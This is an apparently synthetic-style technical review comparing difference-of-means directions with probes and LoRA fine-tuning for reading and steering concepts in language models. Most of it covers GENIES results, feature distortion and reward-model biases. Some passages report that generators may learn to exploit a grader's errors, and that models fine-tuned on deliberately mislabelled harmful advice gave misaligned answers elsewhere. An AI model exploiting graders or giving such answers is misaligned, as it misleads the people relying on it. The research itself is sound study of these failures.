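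The difference of means had no clear advantage at reading concepts from activations, as the two-dimensional example suggested. It carried over about as well as logistic regression and contrast-consistent search in the two larger models, but less well in the smallest. In the larger models, every kind of probe fitted on both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements about numbers classified the Spanish statements with over 95% accuracy.

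The choice of data mattered more. Adding the negated statements about cities improved accuracy on other datasets, mostly on negated statements about Spanish words. We can see why in the example, where the difference of means returns to (2, 0) if we pool equal amounts of data in which f goes with truth and data in which it goes against truth. Without this balance, a probe can do as badly as the one with 38% accuracy. Marks and Tegmark's probes fitted on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets where likely statements tend to be false.

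For steering, the difference of means did have an advantage over logistic regression. It scored higher in 14 of 16 comparisons, which covered four sets of true and false statements, two models, and changes from true to false and from false to true. In the 13-billion-weight model, for example, the difference of means scored 0.77 and logistic regression 0.13 when both were fitted on plain statements about cities. Adding the negated statements raised the scores to 0.85 and 0.33. Both exceptions came from the 70-billion-weight model. In one of them, where the task was to make true statements look false, logistic regression fitted on cities scored 0.99 and the difference of means 0.89.

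The interference argument doesn't fully explain the gap in the smaller model. The tilted vector in our example has an unwanted side effect, but it still shifts truth by the full 2, so we might expect it to change the verdict too. The actual score was 0.13, so real classifier directions probably contain much besides truth and a correction for interference. Some of this is likely coincidence in the sample. When there are more dimensions than training statements, a classifier can use coincidences to fit the training data better, but steering along them doesn't change the model's verdict.

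Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector by its own probe's scores, which makes a tilted vector shorter. In our example its length is 1.6, against 2 for the difference of means, and a larger tilt would shorten it further. Part of the gap between 0.77 and 0.13 could therefore also come from the tilted vector's weaker push. All of this evidence is from 2023, from one family of models that is now old, and from very simple sentences.

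Another experiment also found little difference between a difference of means and logistic regression for reading a concept from activations. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained Bob. They fitted probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on hard questions with Bob, where the model's own answers were wrong. On their scale, 0 means the probe learned Bob's mistakes and 1 means it learned the correct answers. The difference of means scored 0.69, logistic regression 0.68 and linear discriminant analysis 0.60. When they gave the probes the activations for both possible answers to a question, logistic regression scored slightly higher than the difference of means, 0.75 compared with 0.72.

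### The same question at equal strength

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested the split between reading and steering in three newer models: LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. Instead of comparing only the two extremes, they computed a whole range of directions between them:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

Here I is the identity matrix. A small λ corrects strongly for the spread of the activations, and a very large λ gives the difference of means. In our example, raising λ from zero gradually turns the direction from (0.8, −0.6) to (1, 0).

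They also made sure that a direction couldn't score better just by disturbing the model more. They measured how much each direction changed the model's next-token predictions on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia, then compared steering effects at the strength where that change reached the same small value for every direction.

For both truthfulness and sentiment, reading worked best with a substantial correction, while steering worked best closer to the difference of means. With the best reading directions, a random example with the concept scored higher than a random example without it 96 to 98% of the time, compared with 60 to 89% for the difference of means. But when steering for truthfulness, directions near the best reading direction had only 21 to 64% of the effect of the difference of means. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model. In 59 of 60 cases,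 the best direction for steering was at least as close to the difference of means as the best direction for reading.

But the difference of means was not always the best steering vector. For sentiment, directions partway along the range steered 27 to 56% more strongly. Most of that advantage depended on using different texts for fitting and steering. When the texts matched, the advantage disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. For truthfulness in Gemma, matching the texts instead made the difference of means much weaker, and a strongly corrected direction beat it. The general pattern looks solid, but the best direction depends on the model and the prompts.

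These figures all come from held-out examples of the same datasets, so they measure what we lose on familiar data by reading with a plain difference of means, not how well either kind of direction works on unfamiliar data. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, found something similar when they used activations to detect made-up answers in three models of about 7 billion weights. Linear discriminant analysis, with a stabilised estimate of the spread, closed about 73% of the gap between a one-dimensional classifier and classifiers that use the whole activation.

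One reason to accept that loss is that a difference of means changes less than a probe's weights when the training questions change. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports on 150 probes, one for each of 25 tasks at three layers in two models. The researchers trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and compared the two least similar versions using their cosine, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. For the probes' weights, the typical cosine was 0.82 in one model and 0.84 in the other, even though any two versions shared three quarters of their training questions. For the difference of means, it was 0.99.

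The same probes show roughly how large the tilt is in practice. Multiplying a probe's weights by the covariance of the activations should undo the correction for spread, and it gave back almost exactly the difference of means. Before this multiplication, the weights had a typical cosine with the difference of means of only 0.30 in LLaMA and 0.23 in Qwen. Both correspond to an angle of more than 70 degrees, compared with 37 degrees in our two-dimensional example.

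### A worst-case guarantee for steering

In a 2023 blog post for the research group EleutherAI, Nora Belrose gave a different argument for steering with the difference of means. She starts from the worry that our labels may not match the concept the model uses. For instance, the people who wrote the labels may share a misconception, or the model may rely on something that merely correlates with truth.

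Belrose supposes that the model computes its own version of the concept as a linear score, β·h plus a constant, and that we don't know β. Her only assumption about β is that this score predicts our labels better than the best constant guess, which ignores the activation altogether. Writing δ for the difference of means, it follows that

β·δ > 0

To prove this, suppose β·δ were zero or negative. Then the examples we label true would get an average score no higher than those we label false. Under any of the usual measures of prediction error, such a score can't predict the labels better than a constant does, which contradicts the assumption.

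Adding a positive multiple of δ to an activation therefore raises the model's score for every β that fits the assumption. No other direction guarantees this. For example, suppose the model's score uses β = (1, 2), which fits the assumption at a suitable scale because its dot product with the difference of means (2, 0) is 2. Its dot product with the classifier's direction from our first example, (0.8, −0.6), is −0.4, so steering along that direction would make the model treat statements as less true. Belrose proves that, among all vectors of length one, the one along δ gives the best worst-case change in the score.

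The argument also applies to the confounded example, where δ was (3.8, 2.4). If the model reads truth perfectly, with β = (0.8, −0.6), then β·δ is 1.6. This is positive, so adding δ pushes the model towards "true" even on the target data. Using the same δ to read target statements gave 38% accuracy, so imperfect labels can produce a direction that is usable for steering but not for reading.

The guarantee still covers only the sign of the effect, not its size, since β·δ may be tiny. If we knew β, it would be better to steer along β itself. Extending the result to new data requires assuming that the model computes its concept score with the same β there. Adding a vector then changes a linear score by the same amount for every input. However, truth directions can differ between tasks, and a model's later layers are not linear, so adding a large vector may not have the same kind of effect as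 adding a small one. Belrose's theorems cover only editing. In her post, she mentions findings that the difference of means is also robust for detecting concepts when the data change, but she leaves the explanation to future work.

### How fine-tuning can distort features

In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022), Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues compared two ways of adapting a pretrained image model. One was to train only a new final layer, which amounts to fitting a probe. The other was to train all the model's weights along with the new layer.

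A small example similar to theirs shows what can go wrong. Suppose the right answer for an input (x₁, x₂) is 3x₁ + 4x₂. Pretraining has given the network one feature, 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, and the new final layer multiplies this feature by a number a. The feature is perfect, because a = 5 gives the right answer for every input. But x₂ is zero in all the source examples.

Training the probe changes only a. Fitting the source data requires 0.6a = 3, so a = 5, and with that value the probe is also correct on inputs that were not in the source data.

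Fine-tuning changes a and the feature together. Write the feature as b₁x₁ + b₂x₂. The gradient for b₂ contains a factor of x₂, which is always zero, so b₂ stays at 0.8. To fit the source data, fine-tuning needs only ab₁ = 3, and there are many ways to get that. If a starts at zero and the steps are small, a and b₁ grow together and end at about 1.68 and 1.78. The fine-tuned model then computes

3x₁ + 1.34x₂

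The fine-tuned model is right about every source example, but for the input (0, 1) it gives 1.34 instead of 4. Fine-tuning changed the feature only for inputs like the source examples, and the final layer adjusted to that change. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

Stopping early doesn't help in this example, because the coefficient of x₂ is 0.8a, which rises from 0 to 1.34 and never comes near 4. Fitting the probe first helps because fine-tuning then starts from a = 5, where there is no error left to correct, so the parameters don't change.

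Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for networks with two linear layers and squared error, when the target data contain directions that are missing from the source data. If the pretrained features are perfect, the probe has no error on the target data, while fine-tuning from a random final layer always has some. As the features get worse, the proof's lower bound on fine-tuning's error shrinks and eventually reaches zero. Fine-tuning also does better on the source data when the features are flawed, because it can correct them for that data and a probe can't.

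Their experiments with real image models followed this pattern. On the source data, fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy and the probe 82.9%. On ten target datasets, fine-tuning averaged 59.3% and the probe 66.2%. The largest gap came from training on sketches and testing on photographs, clip art and paintings, where fine-tuning scored 55.5% and the probe 79.7%. Fine-tuning did better on two of the ten datasets, both designed to replicate the source data closely. It could also do better when the pretraining was weaker. Fitting a probe first and then fine-tuning was more accurate on average than either method alone, with 85.7% on the source data and 68.9% on the target data.

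The direct evidence for the mechanism is less clear than the accuracy results. In the example, features change for source inputs but not at all in the missing direction. In a model that classified animals, Kumar and colleagues found that features moved by an average of 0.0188 for source images and 0.0167 for target images. Features moved more for source images, as predicted, but only slightly. Fitting the probe before fine-tuning made features move about 20 times less, which is stronger evidence for the mechanism.

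This explanation may not fully apply to language models. A reward model like the ones in GENIES gets a new final layer, as in the example, but a model fine-tuned to write text keeps its pretrained final layer, so the initial mismatch that drives the distortion may be small. LoRA also behaves differently from full fine-tuning, which doesn't change a layer's response to directions missing from the source data. LoRA's correction BAx starts from a random A, so it can change the response to inputs unlike anything in the source data. Its low rank limits how many directions the correction can write to, but changes along those directions can still hurt performance on new data.

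### Does the same thing happen in language models?

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, tested a remedy for distortion in reward models. They had a small language model label pairs of answers, trained a larger one on those labels with LoRA, and then tested the larger one on different datasets about the same broad quality, either helpfulness or harmlessness. Their method, Representation Anchoring, adds a penalty to the training:

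loss = error in matching the labels + λ × (distance from the original activations)²

The distance is between the activations of the model being trained and those of a frozen copy of the original. Its square is averaged over the tokens of both answers, usually at the last layer.

The best example is a LLaMA model trained on one helpfulness dataset, HelpSteer3, and tested on Anthropic's. The large model was 1.5 percentage points more accurate than the small model that had supplied its labels when trained with ordinary LoRA, and 8.2 points more accurate when trained with anchoring. Most of the other gains were much smaller. Over all 24 combinations of model, training dataset and test dataset, anchoring beat ordinary LoRA in 18 and lost in five, and the average improvement was about one percentage point.

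Other ways of limiting fine-tuning also helped. In the HelpSteer3 experiment, stopping early gave an advantage of 3.8 points on Anthropic's data, halving the LoRA rank gave 2.9, and penalizing changes to the weights gave 4.2. The weight penalty also beat anchoring on another dataset. We would expect roughly these results if drift from the pretrained activations causes some of the damage. But the weakest of the three anchoring penalties that Le and colleagues tried worked best, so a good deal of change seems to be useful. They note that their datasets differ in several ways at once, and that they have not shown drift to be the only cause of failure.

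Fine-tuning can change a model's activations a lot. *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026) describes ordinary fine-tuning of a model that takes images and text and controls a robot. The similarity between the model's representations of text before and after fine-tuning fell to 0.34 at layer 24, on a scale where 1 means identical structure. A penalty like Le and colleagues' kept the average across layers at 0.95. Fine-tuning on text may change activations much less, because controlling a robot is very different from answering questions.

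Fine-tuning may also harm generalisation by adding new directions to a model's activations. Wang, He and Ling (2026), in *From Behavior to Geometry*, studied LoRA on the task of deciding which sense of a word a sentence uses. They found that it created new directions for separating the senses, mainly in the middle layers and at the tokens that mattered most for the task. They argue that these directions explain both the high accuracy on familiar text and the poor transfer to other domains. A direction learned from one domain may not represent the same thing in another.

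All of these arguments for leaving activations alone rely on the assumption that the pretrained activations are good. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, examined that assumption with small transformers whose training they controlled completely. They pretrained 278 copies, with different random seeds, on statements about the distances and other geometric relations between cities. The data never gave a city's coordinates, so the copies had to learn the map from these relations. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each copy to compute angles between cities, using cities that were either all in the Americas or all outside them, and tested it on mixtures of the two.

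Most copies learned the familiar cases well, with a median accuracy of 89%. Accuracy on the mixtures ranged from 7 to 50%. Copies whose weights changed less in fine-tuning tended to do better on the mixtures, but the correlation was only −0.40, and it doesn't establish that the changes caused the failures, since copies with a poor map may have needed larger changes. When Yang and Park gave models the true coordinates throughout training, accuracy on the mixtures rose from 17 to 90%. Giving models coordinates shuffled among the cities did not improve accuracy.

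They also fine-tuned all the copies with a penalty on changes to the representation. Copies with a good map still learned the task, but those with a poor map learned less than before, even on the familiar cases that ordinary fine-tuning had let them fit. A difference of means is limited in the same way, but more strictly, because it can only use distinctions that the pretrained activations already contain. Where those are missing or unreliable, fine-tuning may be the only method that works.

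## Did a difference of means beat LoRA in the GENIES tests?

The difference of means beat LoRA on average in GENIES (2023), the first broad comparison of the two methods on unfamiliar data. It averaged 12% on the 15 hard tests and LoRA averaged 4%, on a scale with a ceiling of about 48%. But LoRA did better on eight of the 15 tests, and two of the others account for about four fifths of the gap. Clymer and colleagues had also chosen the 15 partly because ordinary fine-tuning did badly on them. Each method had to judge which of two responses follows an instruction better. Nobody used the directions to steer the model, so the results are evidence only about reading.

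### What the tests covered

The full study has 69 shifts from a source dataset to a target dataset. Clymer and colleagues call a shift extreme when the subject or form of the task changes a lot but the target dataset isn't designed to mislead the grader. For example, a grader may train on Python programming problems and then judge answers about US history. Other extreme shifts go from easy pattern puzzles to hard ones, or from English to Spanish. LoRA did well on many of these. After fine-tuning on the programming problems, LLaMA-30B judged the history questions with 84% accuracy.

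Each probing shift is designed to expose one specific mistake. Some, such as the length test, do this with a confounded feature. Others test whether the grader prefers responses that resemble what people write on the internet. The source data for these are usually everyday instructions mixed with exam questions. The worse responses in the target data might repeat a popular misconception, pander to the user, or make a common mistake in a logic puzzle.

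At test time, the methods could use only one target example at a time, which rules out methods that look for clusters in the target data.

ChatGPT wrote 24 of the 68 datasets entirely, and in most of another 33 it wrote only the worse responses. A grader could therefore have learned to mark down ChatGPT's style, which would make generalisation look better than it is where source and target share that cue. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that all five reward models they tested favoured or penalised the styles of particular language models, although the correlations averaged only about 0.1.

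The labels seem mostly sound. An undergraduate who checked samples from seven of the datasets agreed with 94% of the labels on average, but with only 61% in the dataset where the task is to pick which of two debate forum comments got more upvotes. That dataset is the target of one of the 15 hard shifts.

### How a direction picks the better response

The difference of means in this study uses the outputs of attention heads, selected in much the same way as in *Inference-Time Intervention*:

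1. Keep the 48 heads whose probes are most accurate on the source data, and compute a difference of means for each at the last token.
2. For a new pair of responses, subtract the second response's activation from the first's at each head, and compute the cosine between the result and that head's direction.
3. Average the 48 cosines. If the average is positive, the first response wins.

In symbols, with h₁ and h₂ for the two responses' activations and k for the head:

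c = (1/48) Σ cos(h₁ᵏ − h₂ᵏ, vᵏ)

Suppose there were only two heads. At one, the direction is (3, 0) and the activations differ by (2, −1), so the cosine is 0.89. If the cosine at the other head is −0.20, the average is about 0.35 and the first response wins. A cosine ignores length, so a head with large activations counts no more than one with small activations.

Clymer and colleagues turned c into a probability with a logistic function fitted to the source data. If that function were 1/(1 + exp(−4c)), our average of 0.35 would become a probability of about 80%.

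The LoRA grader instead learned a new scoring layer along with its low-rank corrections. Training lasted 100 steps, with 32 examples per step. Most models had converged by step 50 and then began to overfit, so the researchers saved a copy every 25 steps and kept the one with the lowest evaluation loss. They took the learning rate for LLaMA-30B from an earlier paper and did not tune it, so LoRA might have done better with a different rate.

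The GENIES researchers also tested five other methods, including few-shot classification, which puts five source examples in the prompt. Prompt-tuning learns a few vectors to place before the prompt, without changing the model's weights. Contrast-consistent search looks for a truth direction without using labels. The researchers also devised a hybrid method, contrastive representation arithmetic. It adds a question after each response about whether the response follows the instruction, answers it with "Yes" in one version and "No" in another, and combines the differences between these versions into a direction.

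The last of the seven is linear artificial tomography. Here it also computes a difference of means rather than a principal component, but it uses the residual stream in 16 layers. With the same prompts as the main method, it differs mainly in where it reads the activations. That change lowered the average score on the 15 hard shifts from 12% to 9%.

### How the scores work

Raw accuracy is hard to compare across shifts, because LLaMA-30B may not know enough to do well on some of the targets. Clymer and colleagues therefore combine three accuracies, all on the target task:

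- S is the accuracy of a method fitted on the source data.
- Z is the accuracy of an untrained baseline. It picks the response to which the original model assigns the higher average log probability per token.
- T, the target-tuned capability, is the accuracy of the best available method when fitted on target data.

The scores are then

elicitation = S/T

differential elicitation = (S − Z)/T

If S is 0.60, Z is 0.40 and T is 0.90, elicitation is 0.67, so the grader gets two thirds as many pairs right as it could. Differential elicitation is 0.22, but it would be 0.56 if the method transferred perfectly, because S would then equal T. Averaging that maximum over the 15 hard shifts gives the ceiling of about 48%.

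The researchers computed T from at most 650 target examples, and LoRA was the best method for 81% of the target datasets. T is an imperfect measure because fine-tuning can teach a model something new. For example, LLaMA-7B reached 99% on puzzles about ranking materials by density, and the researchers suspect that it learned to solve them during fine-tuning. In the sycophancy data, certain prompts correlated perfectly with the correct answers, so they computed T for these targets on a cleaned version.

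### The results

In the table, the first three columns of figures give average differential elicitation. "Random" means guessing.

| Method | 15 hard shifts | Extreme shifts | Probing shifts | Accuracy when fitted on target data | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 12% | 7% | 14% | 86% | 0.30 |
| Linear artificial tomography, same prompts | 9% | 1% | 13% | 84% | 0.29 |
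| Contrastive representation arithmetic | 9% | 3% | 10% | 85% | 0.29 |
| Linear artificial tomography, second prompt | 4% | −3% | 11% | 80% | 0.29 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 4% | −20% | 16% | 53% | not given |
| LoRA | 4% | 7% | 9% | 94% | 0.37 |
| Few-shot | 1% | 2% | 0% | 61% | 0.51 |
| Untrained baseline | 0% | 0% | 0% | 55% | 0.49 |
| Random | −1% | −24% | 8% | 50% | 0.01 |
| Prompt-tuning | −1% | −6% | 9% | 84% | 0.34 |

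A ceiling of 48% means the baseline already reached 52% of the target-tuned capability on the hard shifts. With that baseline added back, the difference of means reached 64%, LoRA 56% and guessing 51%. Both methods were much closer to guessing than to the ceiling. On six of the 15 shifts, the difference of means was close to chance or below it.

When both methods were trained on target data, however, LoRA did better, with 94% accuracy compared with 86% for the difference of means. On these figures, someone who expects new data to resemble the training data would choose LoRA.

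The difference of means also had a lower calibration error, which measures how far a method's stated probabilities are from its actual success rate. Clymer and colleagues sorted the predictions into five groups by probability and took the root mean square of the groups' gaps. An error of 0.30 is still large, because the probabilities were typically off by about 30 percentage points. A low error also doesn't show that a grader is accurate, since guessing always gives 50%, is right half the time, and so has almost no calibration error. The extra logistic fit may also have helped lower the difference of means' error.

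### From short answers to long ones

The two methods differed most on the length test, which reverses the link between length and quality. The difference of means scored 0.63, LoRA scored 0.00, and guessing scored 0.52.

We can estimate accuracies from these scores. Guessing is right half the time and scores 0.52, so (0.5 − Z)/T = 0.52. If T was at least 0.9, as it was for most targets, then Z was at most about 0.03. LoRA's score of zero means its accuracy equaled the baseline's, so it picked the shorter response almost every time. The difference of means was about 60% accurate.

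This difference between the methods is large, but most of it is the difference between always being wrong and guessing. Only 0.11 of the 0.63 lies above chance. The other methods that used activations scored between 0.45 and 0.60 on this shift, which is also close to guessing. The difference of means avoided the length rule but captured little else that helped to pick the right answer.

Even that result is better than the two-dimensional example in the previous section would suggest. When a feature separates every source pair, a difference of means should pick it up just as a classifier does. The difference of means may not have failed completely because its 48 heads have equal votes. If some heads mostly track length and others mostly track quality, averaging keeps both, while gradient descent can put nearly all the weight on the easier feature. The study didn't test this explanation.

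### Offers of a reward for disobeying

Another hard shift is from everyday instructions and exam questions to instructions that come with a temptation to disobey. In a simplified example, the responder is told to name an animal that barks and not to answer in capitals, even though doing so would earn $100. The better response follows the instruction and gives up the money. The source data has no examples of this kind of choice.

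Every method in the detailed results scored between 0.01 and 0.03, and guessing scored 0.02. The difference of means therefore did not prevent this failure. Clymer and colleagues interpret the failures as a preference for personas found in internet text, since many people would take the $100. But a grader that consistently favored taking the money would do worse than chance. An accuracy of 50% could also mean that the formatting instruction had no effect on the grader. Distinguishing these explanations would require a test with the same instructions but no offer.

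Both methods did worse when the instruction asked for a wrong answer to a science question. The difference of means scored −0.08 and LoRA −0.09, while guessing scored 0.36. If T was above 0.9, both methods got at most about one pair in ten right. They had apparently learned to prefer correct answers, which usually works for following instructions but fails when the instruction asks for a wrong answer.

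### How much of the advantage is real?

The length shift accounts for about 4 of the 8 percentage points between the methods on the benchmark, because a difference of 0.63 on one shift becomes 0.042 when averaged over 15. A sycophancy test accounts for another 2. The difference of means scored 0.23 on that test, LoRA −0.10 and guessing 0.00, so the difference of means did beat chance here, with an accuracy of roughly 70%. No method was best on every shift, and without the length and sycophancy shifts the averages would be about 7% for the difference of means and 5% for LoRA.

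The choice of shifts also worked against LoRA. Clymer and colleagues wanted a difficult and varied benchmark, so they looked for shifts where standard fine-tuning generalised poorly. If two methods are equally good but fail on different shifts, keeping only the shifts where one of them failed will make the other look better.

The table suggests that this happened. LoRA's 4% on the hard shifts is lower than its averages of 7% on extreme shifts and 9% on probing shifts, so those averages must include shifts outside the benchmark. The difference of means also averages 7% on extreme shifts, and it beats LoRA by 5 points on probing shifts. Its overall lead is therefore between 0 and 5 points, whatever the mix of the two kinds, compared with 8 points on the benchmark.

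Even the difference of means' lead over LoRA on probing shifts should be read with caution. Many of these targets are built so that an obvious rule gives the wrong answer, and a method can gain simply by dropping the rule. Guessing scores 8% on these shifts. The difference of means gains 6 points and LoRA gains 1 when measured from guessing instead of from the baseline. Contrast-consistent search has the highest score, 16%, although it was right only 53% of the time when fitted on the target data. A method so close to chance on data it was fitted to is unlikely to have found the concept of following an instruction.

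The study also doesn't show which property of the difference of means helped. The method keeps the weights fixed, uses averages instead of gradient descent, and uses activations from many heads instead of the last layer. An ordinary probe trained on the same 48 heads would have separated the effect of averaging from the other two, but none of the seven methods was such a probe. Prompt-tuning also keeps the weights fixed and did no better than guessing on the hard shifts, though the vectors it adds change the later activations.

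In LLaMA-30B, a difference of means sometimes avoided a misleading rule that LoRA followed, and it matched LoRA on extreme shifts despite being less accurate on familiar data. This is useful to know when a feature may be confounded. However, the results don't establish that the direction represented instruction-following, and its failures on six of the shifts are good evidence that it often didn't.

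### Why the graders preferred predictable text

The untrained baseline turned out to be important for explaining LoRA's mistakes as well as for scoring. It chooses the response with the lower perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to the model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log P(tokenᵢ))

LoRA tended to do well on the same shifts as this baseline, which picks the more probable response, with a correlation of 0.7. The LoRA grader agreed with the baseline on 70% of target examples but was right on only 66%.

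This is surprising because the grader's scoring layer starts out random. If the labels for good and bad responses were swapped, the grader would learn the opposite preference, so it has no built-in tendency to reward probable text. A difference in capability doesn't explain the pattern either, because T was close to 1 for most targets and hardly correlated with LoRA's accuracy.

Predictability might instead be a confounded feature, like length. Good answers are often more predictable because there are fewer ways to get an answer right than wrong. In the source data, picking the more predictable response was right 78% of the time for extreme shifts and 67% for probing shifts. If the graders had learned this cue, they should have relied on it most where it worked best in the source data, but that correlation was weak (0.2). Clymer and colleagues also fine-tuned graders on datasets where the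 cue usually gave the wrong answer. If confounding were the explanation, these graders should have done badly where the baseline did well. The two accuracies showed no clear relationship, which is evidence against confounding but doesn't rule it out.

The GENIES paper suggests that fine-tuning more readily picks up features that are common in the pretraining data, such as a helpful or agreeable manner. A grader could therefore favour predictable text without measuring how predictable it is. The paper describes its evidence for this as weak, but later work on newer reward models makes the general idea more plausible.

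*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) used ten leading reward models, each built on either Llama or Gemma, to score one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama models ranked words about achievement and ability higher, and the Gemma models ranked words about love and friendship higher. The same split appeared in the probabilities that the underlying language models gave to those words before any reward training. The difference persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models from the two families on identical data.

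*RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark of reward models, found a related effect, in which reward models ranked the output of their own base model slightly higher than other reward models did. Both results show that the pretrained model can still shape a grader's preferences after fine-tuning, though neither shows that graders reward low perplexity as such.

The difference of means may not avoid this influence, since its direction comes from the same pretrained activations. In GENIES, most methods also beat the baseline on the same shifts, which Clymer and colleagues take as a sign that the methods used similar features.

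### What a few target examples changed

When Clymer and colleagues mixed target examples into LoRA's training data, its accuracy on the sycophancy shift rose sharply after just a few, but the length shortcut persisted. A handful of target labels could therefore fix one of the two failures behind the difference of means' lead.

The researchers did not run the experiment with a difference of means, but we can predict roughly what would happen to each of its directions. With six target pairs among 650, the average becomes

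v = (644/650) v_source + (6/650) v_target ≈ 0.99 v_source + 0.01 v_target

If a confounded feature contributes 3 to the source direction and −3 to the target direction, it still contributes 2.94 to the mixture. Cancelling it completely would take equal numbers of source and target pairs. A few examples therefore have little effect on a difference of means, whether they are odd ones that would distort it or good ones that would correct it. LoRA can use six examples much more effectively, at least when they contradict a rule that it doesn't strongly favour.

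If people can label even a few cases of the new kind, adding them to the fine-tuning data may help more than switching to a direction, but GENIES was motivated by the case where people can't label any.

### Text generators and newer reward models

All the graders in GENIES choose between two finished responses, and Clymer and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to models that write text. Training a generator on a grader's scores wouldn't solve this problem, because the generator may learn to exploit the grader's errors. The grader would then have to be reliable even in the worst case, and these tests measure only average performance.

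An experiment with newer models shows how large the difference can be. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune reward models and the corresponding language models on the same 1,000 pairs of medical advice, with the harmful response labelled as the better one. They then tested the models on pairs from eight areas, including law, careers and sport. Training raised the share of test pairs in which the Llama reward model preferred the harmful response from 0% to 88%. For the Llama language model, the share rose from 25% to 54% when it was trained to imitate the harmful responses, and to 67% when it was trained on the pairs to make the harmful response more probable relative to the other one.

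With Qwen the difference was larger, at 92% for the reward model and 46% and 30% for the two versions of the language model. The comparison is imperfect because it uses scores for one kind of model and probabilities for the other. But when the language models wrote their own answers to open-ended questions, the imitation-trained ones gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers at most 8% of the time, and those trained on pairs never did. The same method and data can generalise very differently in a model that grades answers and a model that writes them, so LoRA's 4% in GENIES doesn't estimate how a fine-tuned chatbot would generalise.

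Making graders larger may not have been enough to solve the problem. Among models with 3 to 30 billion weights, larger ones fine-tuned with LoRA generalised better on extreme shifts but, on average, no better on probing ones. That range is narrow by current standards, and training has also changed. Puri and Prakash report that the reward models they started from were trained on 26 million curated pairs, compared with 650 in GENIES.

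More data has changed the length bias without removing it. Fein and colleagues compared wrong solutions to school maths problems with correct ones that were either concise or padded to about 477 words. An older reward model gave the padded solutions higher scores. Several recent models, whose developers had tried to remove that bias, overcorrected and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one.

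They reduced both errors with a difference of means between long and concise correct solutions. Writing p for this direction, scaled to length one, they removed its component from each activation before the model computed its score:

h′ = h − (p·h)p

The correction also worked on text unlike the maths problems. In the older model, the correlation between length and reward on a general benchmark fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Sycophancy was harder to correct. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could otherwise get right, the five models agreed with the user between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement couldn't reduce this without side effects, such as making the models less likely to agree when the user was right.

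## What do later tests of classifiers on unfamiliar data show?

In the studies that followed GENIES, probes did better than fine-tuned models on some unfamiliar data and worse on other data. The fully fine-tuned model clearly beat them in the study with the most training data. The most reliable advantage of probes is that they take almost no compute to run. No one seems to have published a rerun of GENIES on newer models, so the evidence comes from other tasks. Most of the probes are trained classifiers rather than differences of means, so these studies compare frozen activations with fine-tuned ones and provide little evidence about how well averaging works.

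### Predicting the side effects of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model for one purpose can make it more willing to help with harmful requests. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, wanted to predict such changes without running every safety test on every model. They downloaded 213 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B and tested them on 1,523 prompts from safety benchmarks, in 13 categories such as cyberattacks and fraud. A language model scored the answers. The researchers compared these scores with the original model's and labelled each version safer, unchanged or riskier in each category. A finer set of labels also recorded how large the change was.

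They then trained two kinds of predictor on these labels. The first, an introspection adapter, is an extra LoRA that makes a fine-tuned model answer questions about how its behaviour has changed. The second, a probe, predicts the same label from the activations at the last token of the same question. The probe was either a linear probe on one layer or a small neural network on all layers, whichever did better on validation data, so it wasn't always a single direction. Training used about four fifths of the versions and nine of the categories, or roughly 1,500 combinations.

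| Test data | Probe | LoRA adapter | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| New versions, familiar categories | 48.5 | 51.9 | 39.5 |
| Familiar versions, new categories | 54.1 | 49.4 | 30.4 |
| New versions, new categories | 36.8 | 35.3 | 33.7 |

Each figure is the average of accuracy and an F1 score that gives rare and common labels equal weight. The last column shows the score from always predicting the most common label in the training data.

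The probe won in two of the three settings, but it may have won on familiar versions just by recognising the version. A version that became riskier in the nine training categories probably became riskier in the other four as well, so the probe could predict the label without detecting anything about the new category. Yoshida and colleagues suggest something similar. When both the versions and the categories were new, the two methods were only 1.5 points apart, and one of LoRA's accuracy figures had a standard deviation of more than 10 points over three training runs. In that setting, always giving the most common label would have been more accurate than either method.

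Yoshida and colleagues also designed an adapter that takes the changes made by fine-tuning as a separate input. It scored 41.3 in the hardest setting, 6 points above the ordinary LoRA adapter. So in that setting, the design of the fine-tuned classifier mattered more than the choice between LoRA and a probe.

### Grading responses from 130 examples

Chai, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment*, use averaged activations to turn a general model into a grader. They run the model on a few graded examples and average the outputs of selected attention heads at the last token. To grade a new response, they replace those heads' outputs with the averages, ask the model whether the response meets the criterion, and use the probability of "Yes" as the score. The method is partly steering because it changes the model's activations, though not its weights.

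The 2025 preprint compares the method using averages with rank-16 LoRA, using 130 examples and the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On RewardBench, a collection of better and worse responses to the same prompts, the averages reached 77.2% accuracy and LoRA reached 73.6%. The unmodified model scored 72.0% when asked directly which response was better. Most of the gap between the averages and LoRA came from reasoning questions, and LoRA did slightly better on difficult chat. LoRA may have had too little training, since it barely improved on the unmodified model. It was trained for only three passes over the 130 examples, while selecting the heads took 600 optimisation steps.

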